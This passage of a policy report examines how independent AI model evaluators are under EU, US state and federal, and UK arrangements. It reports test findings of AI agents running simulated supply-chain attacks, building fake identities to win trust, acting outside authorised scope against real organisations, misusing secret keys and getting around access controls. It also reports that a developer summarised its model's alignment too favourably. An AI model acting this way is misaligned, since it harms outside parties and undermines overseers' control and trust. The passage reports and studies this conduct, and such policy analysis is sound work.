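Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. It can do this to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, but they must be independent of any AI provider. It can also demand access to the model and its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

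If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, Article 93 lets the Commission tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can put its case to the Commission first and challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The other instruments in the table all give an evaluator's finding less force.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to do so. Article 92 also requires it to adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work and how it selects experts. It drafted these in 2026, but it is unclear whether it has adopted a final version. The details matter because "independent of any provider" could mean only that an expert doesn't work for one, or it could also exclude someone who owns shares in a developer or left one last month.

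Article 92 is the closest of the laws in force to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, because the developer can't choose its evaluator. But the AI Office needs one of the two legal grounds to evaluate a model, so random rechecks like Gujarat's would be harder to justify.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the act goes significantly further than the other two states' laws because it requires developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. This requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

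Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor verifies compliance rather than safety. A developer that promises three days of outside testing for each model in its published framework can pass that part of the audit by keeping the promise, even though three days is too short.

A compliance audit could still help evaluators. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's framework must address third-party evaluations and the risks of using models internally. Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish (DLA Piper, 2026). If OpenAI promised in its framework that evaluators could speak to any employee, an auditor could check whether it had kept that promise, and OpenAI could face a penalty if it had not.

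Developers may respond by promising less. OpenAI's phrase "available and feasible", for instance, would give an auditor very little to check.

The law requires the auditor to be independent but lets the company hire it, as under the old system in Gujarat. Much will depend on how strictly the state interprets "independent", for example whether it would accept an auditor that also earned large consulting fees from the developer. The law's requirements on access, reporting and publication should at least make a bad result harder to hide than under a private contract.

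If a developer disputes an audit, only the Illinois Attorney General can take the matter further. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first-violation penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must be audited. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million for refusing the Commission access to a model, 200 times the highest Illinois penalty. Such a company would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a bad audit than about the Illinois penalty.

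### California and New York

California's governor approved two laws on the people who check AI systems on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for the independent verification organisations that Fathom campaigns for. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says that the state's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme and that verifiers will need appropriate expertise. The agency must certify verifiers by 1 January 2028, according to an article on the senator's website, *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

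The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is only 1,669 words long, so the agency will probably have to settle many details, giving evaluators and developers another chance to argue over what counts as a conflict of interest.

The other law, AB 1405, covers the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises the March version of the bill, which used the term "enrollment". That version prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure of information, and required the Government Operations Agency to manage reports of misconduct. The legislature amended the bill before passing it, so the final prohibitions may differ.

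A badly drafted ban on conflicts of interest could stop useful work. The article on McNerney's website reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. If the law had barred evaluators from accepting anything of value from a developer, METR would have had to raise that money elsewhere or do less analysis, while a ban on fees alone would not have covered the credits. A better rule would let evaluators accept free use of a model only for the evaluation and require them to publish the amount.

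New York's RAISE Act, like California's 2025 transparency law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither law requires an audit like Illinois's, according to Latham & Watkins. In New York, an evaluator's independence therefore depends on what the developer chooses to promise.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would address the weakness in the Illinois law by requiring two checks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, a licensed verifier would assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and a third-party auditor would then certify that the company follows it. In the earlier example, the verifier could reject the promise of three days of testing as too weak, whereas an Illinois auditor could only check whether the company had kept it.

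According to one sponsor's statement, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the bill would cover only a handful of companies because coverage depends on how much they invest in AI research and development. Even licensed verifiers would therefore depend on very few clients.

The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident". It also counts a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The exception is sensible, since evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose and shouldn't have to treat each instance as a critical incident. But it means a worrying test result might reach the government only if the verifier or the auditor passed it on.

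Two members of Congress introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, with four others listed as sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Evaluators can't rely on the bill's protections yet, and its text may change.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

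As reported, the terms don't specify who picks the auditor, which conflicts disqualify it, who outside the company gets its report or what happens if the company disagrees with it. A company could keep its promise by giving METR free access to everything, or by hiring a firm that sells the company's products, sending the report to its own directors and rejecting the conclusions in private. Because these arrangements are so different, the public would need to know which one a company had chosen.

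The Accord may still help an evaluator in negotiations, because a chief executive who has promised the president an external auditor can't easily claim that outsiders are too great a security risk. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord, and that person could make it much more useful by publishing standard terms for the auditors and a list of the companies that have accepted them.

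### Who controls the UK's institute?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Taxpayers fund it, so a developer can't threaten its income by choosing another evaluator. AISI has published its own evaluations of models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI's access depends on the companies' cooperation. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It isn't a regulator, and it has no legal power to enter a developer's offices or stop a release. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft, so it has reasons other than money to stay on good terms with the industry.

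Ministers set AISI's direction. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, shifted its focus towards crime and national security, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. A government can reasonably set priorities for a body it funds, but a private evaluator with several donors is less exposed to one funder's change of policy.

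Politics can also affect when AISI publishes. Its list of posts has nothing dated between 20 May and 23 August 2024, which included a general election and a change of government. British departments normally publish less during election campaigns. AISI was also new and small at the time, so the gap doesn't show that anyone held back a finding. But a developer that released a dangerous model during a campaign might face less public comment from AISI than at other times.

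### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show what a government evaluator can and can't do. AISI gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it couldn't reach any real network.

AISI tested whether Astra would go beyond the challenge and attack outsiders, for example through a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people use. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

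In some runs, Astra created fake identities and made useful contributions to a software project so that the project's developers would trust it and later accept malicious code. It often asked permission before certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

AISI qualified this result because Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI noted that in real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

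### What OpenAI knew before the launch

All of these findings are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, the day the rollout began. The card's log of later changes doesn't list AISI's section as an addition, so OpenAI apparently knew about the simulated attacks before it released the model.

OpenAI says AISI had also warned it earlier, on 3 August, that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had acted outside its authorised scope during another test. That test was connected to the real internet.

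OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's results and caveats in the card. But the card's opening summary described Astra as better aligned than Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter announcement, repeated this description without mentioning AISI's findings.

AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. AISI said that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

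The system card's section on AISI's attack test had no figure for Sol, so readers couldn't tell from it that AISI had found Astra to be worse. Nothing public shows whether AISI gave OpenAI this comparison before the launch. The 29.2% may also come from a different version of the test than the card's 12% does, or from the follow-up experiments AISI was running at the time.

OpenAI also had evidence for its claim. It took more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how each model would have continued them. Its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. These included using a secret key without permission and getting around an access control.

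Both results can be right because they come from different kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's rates with those TNW reported, using hypothetical values for the share of tasks that resemble AISI's test.

| Share of tasks like AISI's test | Serious misbehaviour by Astra | Serious misbehaviour by Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.35% | 0.20% |

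On these figures, Astra misbehaves less overall as long as fewer than about one task in 320 resembles AISI's test. This estimate is rough. It favors Astra by treating a supply-chain attack as no worse than a misused key, but disadvantages it by ignoring the safeguards on the public version. Still, it shows that OpenAI's claim needed a qualification, such as "on our staff's ordinary coding tasks".

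### Why the finding didn't stop the release

AISI had no power to delay Astra, and there is no public sign that it asked OpenAI to delay it. After a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership decided that its safeguards were sufficient. The safeguards include a monitor that can pause a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour, although OpenAI admitted that harm could occur before the monitor intervened.

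The card's section on AISI contains no reply from OpenAI. The company could have said that it considered the attacks unlikely outside a simulation, or that it expected the monitor to catch them. AISI could then have tested either claim.

AISI's position did allow it to publish a result that undercut one of OpenAI's main claims about a new product. Apollo Research also tested Astra, over three days, and believed the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. That warning also appears in OpenAI's card, but well below the company's more confident summary, whereas an evaluator with its own report can put its most important point first.

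But AISI's comparison came too late for anyone deciding on the first day whether to use Astra. If AISI and OpenAI had agreed before the tests on a publication date, both accounts could have appeared together, and AISI could have left its follow-up experiments for a second report.

### An incident at the evaluator

The test that AISI warned OpenAI about on 3 August was AISI's own and had begun on 25 July. The AI agents in it took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved Sol, and models from another laboratory were responsible for the rest. AISI later examined in a post why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

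AISI had given the agents live internet access and had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers to measure its full abilities. OpenAI wrote that the agents' instructions identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had contributed. It informed GitHub, the software platform involved, and helped remove what the agents had left behind.

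AISI had found the problem, but it had a reason to play down its own mistakes, just as a developer does after an incident. It said it planned to have METR carry out an independent review and that the two were still working out the scope. That put AISI in the position of a sponsor, since it had chosen its evaluator and was negotiating what METR would examine.

METR has a milder conflict of interest when it reviews AISI than when it reviews Anthropic, because it doesn't rely on AISI for access to models. But an organisation under review shouldn't choose its own reviewer, even if it is a public body. A parliamentary committee could choose the reviewer and receive the report at the same time as AISI.

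### The American centre and the NSA

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Commerce Department. Like AISI, it tests developers' models under voluntary agreements and can't block a release. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute and gave it the added job of guarding against foreign regulations that burden American technology companies. The same office therefore tests American models and defends the interests of the companies that make them.

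AISI's list of posts suggests how such priorities might affect what the public learns. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes reported on joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The next joint model test on the list, from July 2026, covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The institutes found that it trailed the leading American models at cyberattacks.

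That finding may be accurate, and CAISI may have tested American models in the meantime and reported the results privately. But a government can mislead the public with accurate results by publishing mainly those for its rivals' models. Requiring CAISI to publish at least a summary of every evaluation, whichever country the model came from, would prevent this.

In June 2026 a White House executive order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in a new voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their newest models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

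The NSA is expert in computer security and can work with secrets that a private evaluator would never see. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it might want to use a model that finds unknown security flaws as well as assess its dangers. The agency could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who would use it. It also classifies much of its work, so its findings could influence the government without reaching the public.

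### Commercial pressure or political pressure?

Government evaluators mostly have a political sponsor instead of a commercial one. AISI doesn't lose money if OpenAI dislikes a report, and it showed with Astra that it can publish an unwelcome result. But ministers control its budget and remit, and they may be courting investment from the company it is testing. CAISI's leaders answer to a department whose purpose is to promote American business. The Pentagon's test office had stronger legal protection than either of them, and a single order still removed much of its staff.

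Government evaluators like AISI also face some commercial pressure, because a developer that stopped cooperating would leave them with only public models to test. A legal right of access would solve this problem. The AI Office has such a right, so it can risk annoying a developer more than AISI can.

Political pressure biases evaluators less predictably than commercial pressure does. A developer almost always wants a favourable finding about its own model. A government might want one too, but it might also want a harsh finding about a foreign model or a company it has quarrelled with. Readers therefore can't assume that a government evaluator's reports are too favourable.

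It also makes a government evaluator useful alongside private ones. If METR and AISI tested the same model and reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to blame the result on either one's sponsor, although both could be wrong if the model recognised their tests. If they disagreed, outsiders would know where to look more closely.

Governments could make their own evaluators more independent by copying some of the rules for the Pentagon's test director. The head of AISI could send the same report to ministers and Parliament on the same day, with any ministerial comments in an appendix. Giving the head a fixed term would add a protection that the test director lacks. In 2024 the British government proposed turning AISI into an arm's-length body, and that change would be a good opportunity to write these rules into law.
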